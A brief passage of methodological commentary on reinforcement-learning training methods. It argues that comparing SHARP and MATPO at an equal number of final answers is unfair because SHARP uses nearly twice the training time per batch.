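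Zhang leaves open whether a fixed amount of computation is better used for more runs with crude credit or fewer runs with precise credit. C3's experiments compare methods using the same number of final answers, but SHARP outperformed MATPO while taking almost twice as long to train on each batch. A fairer test would let MATPO use the extra time to sample more runs of each question.
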